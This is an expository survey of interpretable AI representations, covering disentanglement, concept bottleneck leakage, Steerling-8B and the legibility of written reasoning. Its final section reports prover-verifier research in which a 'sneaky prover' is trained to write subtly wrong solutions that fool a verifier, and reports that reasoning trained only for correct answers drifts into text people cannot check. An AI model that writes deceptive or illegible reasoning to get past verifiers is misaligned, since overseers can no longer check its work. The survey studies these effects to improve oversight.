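In a simplified case, images vary in two independent, normally distributed factors, position and size, which affect the image in unrelated ways. Leaving out position would cause an average squared error of 8, and leaving out size an error of 2. The encoder and decoder compute only weighted sums. If each factor has its own coordinate, the encoder can store position precisely and size roughly. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, both coordinates contain some of each factor and need the same precision,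 which is wasteful. The table gives the results after the noise and the weights have adjusted to each arrangement.

| | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with one factor per coordinate | 3.08 | 4.77 |
| Loss with the axes turned by 45 degrees | 3.20 | 5.01 |
| Squared error of the rebuilt image, one factor per coordinate | 1 | 2 |

Doubling β doubles the penalty for mixing the factors, from 0.12 to 0.24, but it also doubles the reconstruction error. Once β reaches 4, storing size adds more to the loss than it removes, so every rebuilt shape comes out at the average size.

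If both factors changed the image equally, rotating the axes would not increase the loss at any β. This may explain why two sliders of a VAE trained on dSprites moved the shape diagonally, as one participant noticed in a study by Ross and colleagues. Horizontal and vertical movement change about the same number of pixels, so training did little to favor the axes that people would choose.

Two later variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, put the extra penalty on the total correlation, which measures how far the coordinates are from being independent. The aim is to separate the factors while losing less detail.

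### Why the data cannot pick the readable axes

Independence alone can't identify the right coordinates. Let z₁ stand for size and z₂ for brightness, and suppose they are independent standard normal variables. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new coordinate has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½(Var z₂ − Var z₁) = 0. Because u₁ and u₂ are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so they have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. A decoder that rotates the axes back before drawing therefore produces the same images equally often. We can't determine which pair of coordinates to use from unlabelled images, however many we collect. Yet a change in size alters only one of the z coordinates and both of the u coordinates. An output head can compensate for any invertible linear change to a finished model's coordinates,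 so the model's outputs don't determine which coordinates to use, and here the data don't either.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) prove a more general result. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations preserve the distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. A method that learns without labels therefore needs built-in biases, such as the β-VAE's bias toward separating factors with different effects on the pixels. These biases must also match the factors people care about.

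To see how well existing preferences work, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods at six strengths with 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59 percent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a model with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting. The researchers also could not find the good runs without labels, because measures such as reconstruction error had no consistent relation to disentanglement.

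The penalties also did not work quite as intended. They made the randomly drawn coordinates less correlated, but later models usually receive the means. As the penalty increased, the means generally became more correlated for all but one of the methods the researchers plotted.

A little supervision makes a large difference. Locatello (2021) reports in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* that labels for 0.01 to 0.5 percent of the images were enough to train and identify disentangled models on all seven datasets. For a collection of 500,000 images, that is 50 to 2,500 labeled images.

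People may not even have to name the factors. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses pairs of images that share some factors. If two drawings differ only in size, only z₁ changes between them, whereas u₁ and u₂ both change. Such a pair therefore rules out the turned axes, which no number of separate images could do.

### Reading one factor or comparing several

Advocates of disentanglement expected it to make representations easier to read and to let later models learn downstream tasks from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested the second expectation by training simple classifiers to recover each factor from the representation. They divided the classifiers' accuracy after 100 labelled examples by their accuracy after 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios.

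This ratio is an imperfect measure, since a representation with 30 percent accuracy in both cases gets the top score of 1. Locatello and colleagues also warn that the result might change with other models, because few of theirs were well disentangled.

Two of the same researchers then worked with van Steenkiste on a harder task, based on the picture puzzles in intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a grid of three rows of three images, with the last image missing and six candidates to fill the gap. Within each row, one to three factors stay the same, such as the object's colour or size. The wrong candidates are copies of the right answer, altered to break this pattern.

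Van Steenkiste and colleagues trained 360 encoders on single images, froze them, and trained ten reasoning networks on each. Networks that used more disentangled representations learned faster. During the first 20,000 training steps, two of the disentanglement scores correlated strongly with accuracy, much more so than reconstruction error did. By 100,000 steps, that correlation was no longer strong, and reconstruction error predicted accuracy better.

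The two tasks require different representations. In this example, three images in a row all have size 1 and have colour values of 0, 2 and 5. The table compares a disentangled code with one that stores the sum and difference of size and colour.

| Image | Size and colour | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Second | 1, 2 | 3, −1 |
| Third | 1, 5 | 6, −4 |

In the disentangled code, the first number is the same in all three images, which reveals the pattern. In the other code, both numbers change. A classifier that reports only the size can use either code, since averaging the other code's sum and difference gives the size. With that code, a reasoning network has to find such a combination for every factor and then compare images. Its training signal also identifies only the right candidate, not the factor that mattered.

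This explanation is probably incomplete. Locatello and colleagues measured efficiency with decision trees. These examine one coordinate at a time, so a disentangled code should have been easier for them to use too. What counts as "few" examples also differs greatly between the studies. Van Steenkiste and colleagues used 32 new puzzles per step, so 20,000 steps amount to 640,000 puzzles. Their result does not show that disentanglement helps with only a hundred labels.

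Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, questioned whether disentanglement had caused the faster learning. They repeated the experiment with 360 disentangling VAEs and 360 encoders trained with BYOL. BYOL trains an encoder to give altered copies of an image similar representations, and does nothing to separate factors. They tried two kinds of reasoning network, each trained for 10,000 steps, well within the period when disentanglement had seemed to help. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best encoder of each type.

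| Puzzle images and reasoning network | Disentangling VAE | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| 3D scenes, relation network | 84.8 | 87.1 |
| 3D scenes, transformer | 87.0 | 88.0 |
| Flat shapes, relation network | 68.7 | 72.2 |
| Flat shapes, transformer | 66.4 | 78.1 |

The differences for 3D scenes were small compared with the variation between reasoning networks, but the BYOL encoders were at least as good as the VAEs. They were far less disentangled, scoring 0.12 and 0.13 on the 3D scenes, compared with 0.60 and 0.68 for the VAEs.

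Accuracy on the puzzles depended more on informativeness than on disentanglement. Nai and colleagues measured informativeness by how well linear probes could recover the factors, and among encoders with similar informativeness, disentanglement added little. The more disentangled encoders in van Steenkiste and colleagues' earlier study may therefore have done better because their information was easier to extract. That study compared disentanglement with reconstruction error, which shows whether the information is present but not whether a simple model can extract it.

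*Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) concludes that methods based on generative models, such as VAEs, have not consistently produced representations useful for downstream tasks. It adds that there is still no well-founded theory of how to interpret features that are useful.

### Do people find the coordinates clearer?

Disentanglement may help people even if it does not help a later model. Ross and colleagues compared models' disentanglement scores with how often people could match a target image by moving sliders. On dSprites, people did better with the models that had higher scores. They matched 15 percent of the targets with an autoencoder (score 0.14), 51 percent with a VAE (0.40), and 75 percent with a model built so that each slider controlled one true factor (1.00).

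Researchers can't calculate these scores for handwritten digits, which have no agreed list of factors, but they can still use the slider test. The table gives the results for models with five coordinates. In the last model, researchers used labels to make one coordinate represent the digit's identity, and people set that coordinate with buttons instead of a slider.

| Model | Targets matched, % | Reconstruction error |
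|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38 | 15.5 |
| VAE | 40 | 16.2 |
| β-TCVAE | 62 | 25.4 |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 73 | 20.8 |

Readability came with worse reconstruction here, as both versions of the β-TCVAE reconstructed digits less accurately than the autoencoder. The gap was wider with ten coordinates, where the autoencoder's error fell to 7.2 while the labelled model's stayed at 20.7. But adding labels to the β-TCVAE improved both readability and reconstruction, so the unlabelled version was not on the trade-off frontier.

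A model with blurry reconstructions can draw fewer different images, which might make targets easier to hit by luck. Ross and colleagues argue that this can't explain the whole pattern, since people did better with the labelled model than with the unlabelled one even though the labelled model drew a wider range of digits. In a separate session where volunteers thought aloud, several of them independently gave the same names, such as "rotate", to some of the labelled model's sliders. On average, only a fifth of the volunteers could name any given slider of the autoencoder.

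Much of the labelled model's advantage probably came from the buttons for choosing the digit, which every volunteer in that session mentioned. The reported gap may be too small, though, because the online study excluded anyone who matched no digits. For the models with ten coordinates, 88 percent of participants remained after this and the other checks for the labelled model, but only 42 percent for the autoencoder, so the results leave out many of the people who found the autoencoder hardest.

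### Combinations that training left out

Disentanglement might also help a model handle new combinations of familiar properties. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) explains why. If a model has seen large squares and small circles but never a small square, a disentangled code still represents the small square with a familiar value for size and a familiar value for shape.

The evidence from VAEs does not support this. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) describes two earlier studies in which more disentangled VAEs did no better, or did worse, on new combinations. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) rule out insufficient disentanglement as a general explanation. They gave networks perfectly disentangled inputs, a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, and trained them to draw a blurred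 spot at that location. The training images included every horizontal and every vertical position, but no spots in a central region.

When the coordinates pointed to that region, the networks drew several spots, roughly superimposing training images with the right horizontal position on others with the right vertical position. The later layers had mixed the two coordinates again, so the separation at the input was lost before it reached the image.

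Two changes solved the problem. One was to add training images of single stripes, each showing one horizontal or one vertical position. The number of images needed for 90 percent accuracy then grew in proportion to the image's width rather than to the cube of the width. The other was to make the network turn each coordinate into its own pattern of pixels, with penalties that kept the patterns simple. The version without penalties had the lowest error on familiar combinations and the highest on new ones, so someone who tested only on familiar combinations would have chosen it.

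For large vision models, the results are more encouraging. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from the opposite end and ask what a representation must look like if a model does handle new combinations. They consider linear classifiers, one for each concept, trained on only some of the possible combinations. The classifiers must be right on all combinations, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted set they were trained on. For concepts with two values each and standard training, Uselis and colleagues prove that the representation of an input with concept values c₁, …, cₖ must then be a sum

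z = u(1,c₁) + u(2,c₂) + … + u(k,cₖ)

with one vector for each concept's value. Changing one concept must also move the representation at right angles to the movement caused by changing any other. They prove the converse too, so a representation with this structure is enough for such classifiers to generalise.

This structure is close to disentanglement, but each concept has its own direction instead of its own coordinate, so people can't read a concept from a single number. Someone with labelled images can find the direction for "red", for example, by averaging the representations of all red objects and subtracting the overall average.

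Uselis and colleagues looked for this structure in CLIP, SigLIP, DINO and related models. Sums of this kind explained roughly 40 to 60 percent of the variation in the part of the representation that the classifiers used, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. On all three main datasets, models whose representations fitted such a sum better were also more accurate on unseen combinations. This is only a correlation across trained models, but it suggests that a structure people can use may develop because it helps with the task.

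The two results are compatible. Uselis and colleagues studied linear classifiers, which can't mix the concepts again, while Liang and colleagues' networks had many further layers that could. The usefulness of separate factors therefore depends on what the rest of the model does with them.

All of these experiments depend on knowing the factors. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) presents a method that can separate either the attributes of an image or the objects in it, but like most earlier methods, it assumes that developers know in advance which factors they want. Nobody has a complete list of the factors in photographs of a street. Developers who can at least list the properties that matter for a task can take the more direct approach of having people label those properties and training one coordinate to match each label.

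## Concept bottlenecks: making the model decide through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer only from scores for concepts that people have named and labelled. An encoder g maps the input x to a list of scores ĉ = g(x), one per concept, and the output head f computes the answer f(ĉ). For a knee X-ray, the scores might represent bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer might be the severity of arthritis. People can read and change each score. A radiologist who thinks an apparent bone spur is a flaw in the image can set its score to zero and see what severity the model then predicts.

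### Knees and birds

Image classifiers that decide through named concepts existed by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They took an ordinary network, resized one layer to have one neuron per concept, and added a loss that trains each neuron to match its concept's label.

They tried this on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had assessed. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. They trained the models in three ways:

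- **Independent.** The encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the head learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential.** The encoder learns first, and the head then learns from the encoder's scores.
- **Joint.** Both learn together by minimising L_task + λ·L_concept, so a larger λ puts more weight on the concepts.

| Model | Knee error, in grades | Birds misidentified, % |
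|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary network that also predicts the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knees, probably because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. On birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 points higher than the ordinary network's. Koh and colleagues call these results comparable, but the difference is larger than the variation between training runs. The last row of the table shows that learning the attributes as a side task made the ordinary network better at identifying birds, which suggests that the joint model lost accuracy because it had to decide through them.

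In return, the concepts were easier to read from the bottleneck models, which got 3.1 to 3.4 percent of the bird attributes wrong. Linear probes on the ordinary network got 9.3 percent wrong.

A bottleneck can also make learning easier. Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which d input numbers determine k concepts, the concepts determine the answer, and all the relationships are linear. With plenty of data, the independent bottleneck's avoidable error, as a fraction of an ordinary model's, is at most

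((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² is the noise in the answers and σ_C² the noise in the concept labels. With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts, σ_Y² = 4 and σ_C² = 1, this is about 0.21. The knee results fit this pattern, as the sequential model needed only a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network.

Bottlenecks also helped when the background was misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of scenery for training, then shuffled the scenery for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 percent of the birds, while the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2 percent. Several species share each attribute, so each attribute appeared against several types of scenery in training.

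The experiments simulated an expert's corrections by replacing the model's scores with the radiologists' recorded values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best because its head had learned from true values. The bird models needed corrections to several groups of attributes before they improved much. These gains assume an expert who never makes a mistake.

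### How a score can carry more than its name

Suppose two bird species both have red wings and no other concept distinguishes them. The encoder gives "red wing" a score of 0.91 for every photograph of the first species and 0.94 for every photograph of the second. A reader would take both scores to mean that the bird has red wings. But the output head can compute 200 × (score − 0.925), which is −3 for the first species and 3 for the second. Converted to probabilities, these values give the correct species a 95 percent probability each time.

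Joint training rewards this trick because telling the species apart lowers the task loss from 0.69, the loss for a coin toss, to 0.05. The average concept loss rises from zero, the loss for perfect scores, to 0.08. The total loss therefore falls as long as λ, the weight on the concept loss, is below about 8. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for birds.

The trick also means that correcting a concept score can make the prediction worse. If an expert confirms that the wing is red and sets the score to 1, the head computes 15 and assigns the second species a probability of almost 1, even when the bird belongs to the first. Similarly, Koh and colleagues found that replacing concept scores with their true values slightly increased the error of a knee model trained jointly with a small λ.

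Researchers call this leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues define it as a predicted concept containing more information about the answer, or about other concepts, than the true concept does. They trained models with two concepts to predict whether at least one of them was present. When λ was 0.01, the scores for the first concept followed the answer more closely than they followed the concept itself.

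Leakage is likely when the concepts leave out something the task needs. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts describing a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly also change the model's information about spread.

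### Sixty points of accuracy that the concepts cannot explain

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't lower accuracy. One way to expose it is to measure how accurate a model could be if it were given only the true concepts. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) did this for PartImageNet, a set of photographs with 158 classes and only 40 labelled parts. A classifier given the true label of every part was right about 12 percent of the time.

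They then compared hard bottlenecks, which pass the head only a yes or no for each concept, with soft ones, which pass graded scores or vectors. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

| | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts per 100 classes | 56 | 25 | 400 |
| Three hard bottlenecks | 72–73 | 9–10 | 52–70 |
| Three soft bottlenecks | 70–74 | 71–75 | 80–83 |
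| Ordinary network | 73 | 77 | 89 |

On PartImageNet, the soft models got 98 to 99 percent of the concepts right, which is a success by the usual measures. But about 60 percentage points of their accuracy came from information that the concept names don't describe. On birds, where the attributes are detailed enough to identify the species, even hard bottlenecks were as accurate as the ordinary network. A genuine bottleneck can therefore preserve accuracy, but only if the concepts cover what the task needs. Coverage isn't always enough, since the hard models also did badly on Pascal-Part, which has four concepts for every class. Alshami and colleagues note that hard models are difficult to train.

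Parisini and colleagues also proposed a direct measure of leakage, which in Alshami and colleagues' version is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

averaged over the concepts. Here H(y) is the information needed to identify the answer y, and I(c; y) is how much of it the concept c provides. If a bird is equally likely to belong to any of four species, identifying it takes 2 bits. If two of the species have red wings, the true answer about the wing provides 1 bit. A "red wing" score with a different value for each species provides both bits, so its leakage is 0.5.

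*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage of 0.052 for a plain soft bottleneck and 0.108 for a version that treats concepts as probability distributions. A third design scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A low score can therefore mean that the concepts have no influence on the answer. Each figure comes from a single training run.

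Even a correct concept score may not mean that the model detected the concept in the image. Alshami and colleagues tested their bird models on artificial pictures in which one attribute of a species had been swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute only 28 to 34 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They had probably memorised a list of attributes for each species. The usual labelling method makes this more likely. Koh and colleagues, for example, labelled all crows as having black wings if most crows in the data had them. The model may then identify the species first and infer the attributes from it, although it was designed to infer the species from the attributes.

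### Closing the leak

The surest way to prevent leakage is to train the encoder and the head independently and round every score to 0 or 1. Rounding turns both 0.91 and 0.94 into 1, and training the encoder separately from the task doesn't reward it for storing the species in its scores. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in hard models. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, say that hard concepts leak more than soft ones, which is difficult to reconcile with these measurements. Rounding may not be enough if the encoder and head are trained together, because the encoder could still convey the species by giving a wrong yes or no.

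This fix for leakage lowers accuracy on PartImageNet to 9 to 10 percent. Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four causes: too few concepts, too little weight on the concept loss, a head unsuited to the relation between concepts and answer, and concept representations that can hold too much information. These causes suggest less drastic fixes. Adding concepts addresses the most basic cause, but someone has to think of them and label the training examples.

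### Vectors and side channels

Concept embedding models go the other way and give each concept more room. For each concept, the encoder computes a probability p that it is present and two vectors, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". The output head receives the mixture

p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻

The encoder recomputes both vectors for every image. Suppose p is 1 for both red-winged species, but v⁺ is (2, 1) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. The reader sees "red wing, 100 percent" in both cases, but the head can use the second number in v⁺ to tell the species apart. An expert who sets p to 1 doesn't remove this difference, because v⁺ doesn't change.

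In Alshami and colleagues' tests, replacing a plain soft bottleneck with concept embeddings raised accuracy from 71 to 75 percent on PartImageNet and from 70 to 73 percent on birds. But concept embeddings also leak more. *Measuring What Matters* reports a leakage score of 0.098, nearly twice that of the plain version. The inventors of concept embeddings presented them as a way to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Parisini and colleagues argue that they simply favour accuracy, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) suggests that they may be less interpretable than plain bottlenecks. They do respond to corrections, because their training includes random ones, but a useful correction doesn't show that the reader has seen everything the head uses.

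A side channel lets the extra information through more openly, by giving the head unlabelled numbers computed directly from the input along with the concept scores. Koh and colleagues considered this for incomplete sets of concepts but warned that people could no longer change one concept in isolation. If a radiologist sets "bone spur" to zero, the side channel may still carry signs of the spur. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) therefore counts such channels as a source of leakage.

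Sinha and Zhang list side channels among the remedies for leakage. The two views are compatible, because when the extra information has a separate channel, training is less likely to encode it in the concept scores. Those scores may then become more trustworthy, even though they explain less of the answer. People at least know that the channel is there, whereas they can't tell from a concept score of 0.94 that it means a particular species.

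### Concepts that nobody labelled

Some models find their own concepts while they learn the task, so they don't need concept labels. Sinha and Zhang say these unsupervised models are especially prone to losing performance in exchange for interpretability, but give no figures. Without labels, developers have to use penalties to make the concepts readable, and these penalties also restrict what the model can learn. One early design, the self-explaining neural network, penalises concept scores that change sharply when the input changes slightly. This makes the concepts steadier but could make similar classes harder to tell apart.

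The discovered concepts also have no names, so people must work out what they mean from examples, and they may not be the concepts people would choose. In one study of dashboard-camera images that Sinha and Zhang describe, background features dominated the concepts, and red traffic lights hardly appeared in them. Adding a side channel improves the accuracy of these models too, but its effect on interpretability still needs study, according to the survey.

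### Language models with built-in concepts

Concept bottlenecks can work well for sorting texts into categories. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) report in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* that their classifiers were competitive with ordinary language models and sometimes better. Writing text is harder, because knowing that a passage is about cooking doesn't determine whether the next word is "the" or "a".

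The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Its developers, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, first used language models to build a library of 33,732 concepts and label over a trillion tokens of training text with them (a token is a word or part of one). Just before the output head, Steerling splits its activations h into three parts:

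h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for 101,196 unnamed concepts that emerge in training, and ε is the remainder. The head computes a weighted sum of h, so the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to a prediction.

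However, we can learn little about the concepts from this exactness. Because ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts add up to h whatever k and u contain. All of h still reaches the output, so Steerling has one side channel made of unnamed concepts (u) and another with no concepts (ε). Madsen and colleagues discourage the model from relying on ε by randomly blanking it out during training.

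They also tested a version without ε, in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation from four options, fell from about 36 to 31 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Madsen and colleagues kept ε. Even the version without it still had unnamed concepts, so it was not a bottleneck of named concepts.

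#### How much goes through the named concepts?

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6 percent of Steerling's predictions, and for 89.3 percent after training to follow instructions. They calculate this share from the contributions of k, u and ε to a token's score, which I will write as K, U and E:

(|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |E|)

This share counts named and unnamed concepts together. If K is 1.2, U is 2.5 and E is 0.5, the share is 88 percent, but the named concepts supply only 29 percent. The published figure would be the same if K and U swapped values, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from named concepts. It can also be high when the remainder determines the outcome. If K is 3, U is −3 and E is 0.5, the named and unnamed concepts cancel out and the whole score comes from the remainder, yet the concepts' share is 92 percent.

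The concepts' names seem reasonable but imperfect. A language model rated how well each name fits the tokens its concept promotes, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. The fit depends heavily on training choices. In the smaller test models, Madsen and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels some of the time, much as independent training does. When they phased this out completely, the fit score stalled at about 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7. Performance on language tasks stayed the same, so ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the problem, as with leakage in image models.

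#### What it costs

On seven benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6 percent. Six open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 percent, with a mean of 57.8. After Steerling was trained to follow instructions, it fell further behind, averaging 33.6 percent on six benchmarks against a mean of 45.4 for five comparable models. But training the other models took 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the concepts on Steerling's scores.

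Madsen and colleagues therefore also trained small models with and without the concept module. They conclude that it imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. This is plausible, since the module makes up about 89 percent of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4 percent of Steerling. Its penalty is therefore far smaller than that of sparse weights. The evidence at full size is indirect, because it relies on extrapolating from the small models. It also concerns a design that keeps both side channels, so it doesn't show that the penalty would be small for a strict bottleneck.

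#### Can people use the concepts to change the output?

Steerling responds to changes in its concepts. In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), suppressing a group of related concepts reduced the probability of the associated words almost to zero, and adding the group raised it to about the level of an ordinary concept bottleneck. But adding a concept to Steerling also means injecting its direction into earlier layers, so these results don't test the concept scores alone. Steerling also needed extra training to respond this way. In an earlier version, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the developers injected them.

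Correcting a wrong answer is a harder test than changing the subject. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) set Steerling's named concepts to chosen values and concluded that such methods could not correct language models' errors. The study describes the concepts as medical, but Guide Labs built the library from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. The library may therefore have lacked the concepts needed to correct a medical error, just as the biopsy concepts did not include the spread of the cancer.

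## Written reasoning: the accuracy cost of solutions people can check

Steerling's developers had to build a library of named concepts before anyone could read its activations. A chain of thought, the working that a language model writes out before it answers, needs no such library because it is already in words. It is also a representation that people and the model share, since the model uses the same text to compute the rest of its answer.

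Suppose people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and a model is asked for the total. If the model writes "3 × 42 = 126", it can use the 126 in its next step, 42 + 126 = 168, and a person can check both steps.

Written reasoning is not always easy to follow. If training rewards only correct final answers, nothing encourages the model to write steps that people can check. Researchers usually measure legibility, which is how easily a person or weaker model can check a written solution and catch its errors.

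### The legibility tax

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) measured what happens to legibility when training rewards only correct answers. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce rewarded kinds of output. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

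The researchers then gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors were reliable on solutions the model wrote before the training. On later solutions they were slower and less accurate, especially for problems the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model, which they call the prover, against a smaller language model, the verifier. The verifier reads a solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. Ideally, the pair would have two properties:

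- **Completeness.** The prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every one of its solutions.
- **Soundness.** The verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even one from a similar model trained to fool it.

A verifier that accepts everything can be complete but not sound, and one that rejects everything is sound but not complete. Real networks achieve both properties only approximately. The training proceeds in rounds:

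1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each.
2. A single network learns to play two roles, depending on its prompt. As the "helpful prover", it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the "sneaky prover", it earns them for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data. Both networks then go back to their original weights for the next round.

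In the version that worked best, the reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average score of other solutions to the same problem. In this example, the helpful prover has written four solutions with an average score of 1.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Difference from average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Incorrect but fairly convincing | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
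| Correct but unconvincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Incorrect and unconvincing | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The correct but unconvincing solution gets a lower reward than the incorrect but fairly convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness ahead of correctness because training went worse when the reward put correctness first.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The sneaky prover's solutions went from containing several obvious errors to tending to have a single subtle one. The contractors seemed to find these later errors harder to spot, though that result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and the contractors judged its solutions more quickly and accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those from before the training, and far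 more of them were correct.

The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60 and 80 percent, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

Training against a small verifier made solutions clearer to people when the prover had used roughly 60 to 1,000 times as much training compute as the verifier. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict the verifier's mistakes. When the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable, and the provers performed poorly and wrote solutions that were hard to follow.

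Making solutions legible may not require losing as much as 20 points of accuracy. The reward was sometimes higher for a convincing wrong solution than for a clumsy correct one. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. The researchers could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow, although they know of no principled way to decide when to stop.

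Accuracy fell mainly because the same text had to serve as both rough work and finished proof. Someone solving a hard problem may try three approaches and cross out two, which helps them find the answer but makes the page hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested letting one model reason in any form and training another to turn that reasoning into a clear solution.

### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

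Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver only to get correct answers, then froze it and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. The translator also has two roles. As the "faithful translator", it has to keep the solver's final answer and convince the verifier. As the "sneaky translator", it is given the true answer and has to write a convincing solution that ends in a wrong one.

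The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat (7 billion parameters), and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion). For comparison, Kim and Lee also trained a single model to be both correct and convincing, much as Kirchner and colleagues had done. They tested all the models on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6 |
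| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9 |
| Single model trained for both | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so accuracy fell by only about one problem in 1,024. This small loss is unsurprising, since the translator was copying the answer. The important questions are whether the text around the answer became easier to check and whether the comparison with the single model was fair.

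#### What the theorem guarantees

Kim and Lee support the design with a theorem about a game in which the verifier commits to a way of scoring solutions and the translators then respond as well as they can. By this theorem, the game is in equilibrium, meaning no player gains by changing strategy, exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. Completeness here requires the verifier to accept only translations with correct answers, so the solver can be wrong on some problems.

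The theorem relies on how the game rewards its players. A translator that fulfils its role must always earn more than one that doesn't, and among outputs that fulfil the role, more convincing ones must earn more. The verifier has zero loss only if it gives every correct solution it sees a score of 1 and every incorrect one a score of 0. The argument that an equilibrium has the desired properties then goes as follows:

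1. A perfect classifier would have zero loss. The verifier moves first and can choose to be one, so its loss in equilibrium must be zero.
2. If it gave a correct translation a score below 1, its loss would be positive. It must therefore be complete.
3. If any incorrect solution had a score above 0, the sneaky translator would gain by writing that solution, and the verifier's loss would again be positive. It must therefore be sound.
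4. If the faithful translator ever changed the solver's answer, it would earn more by changing it back.

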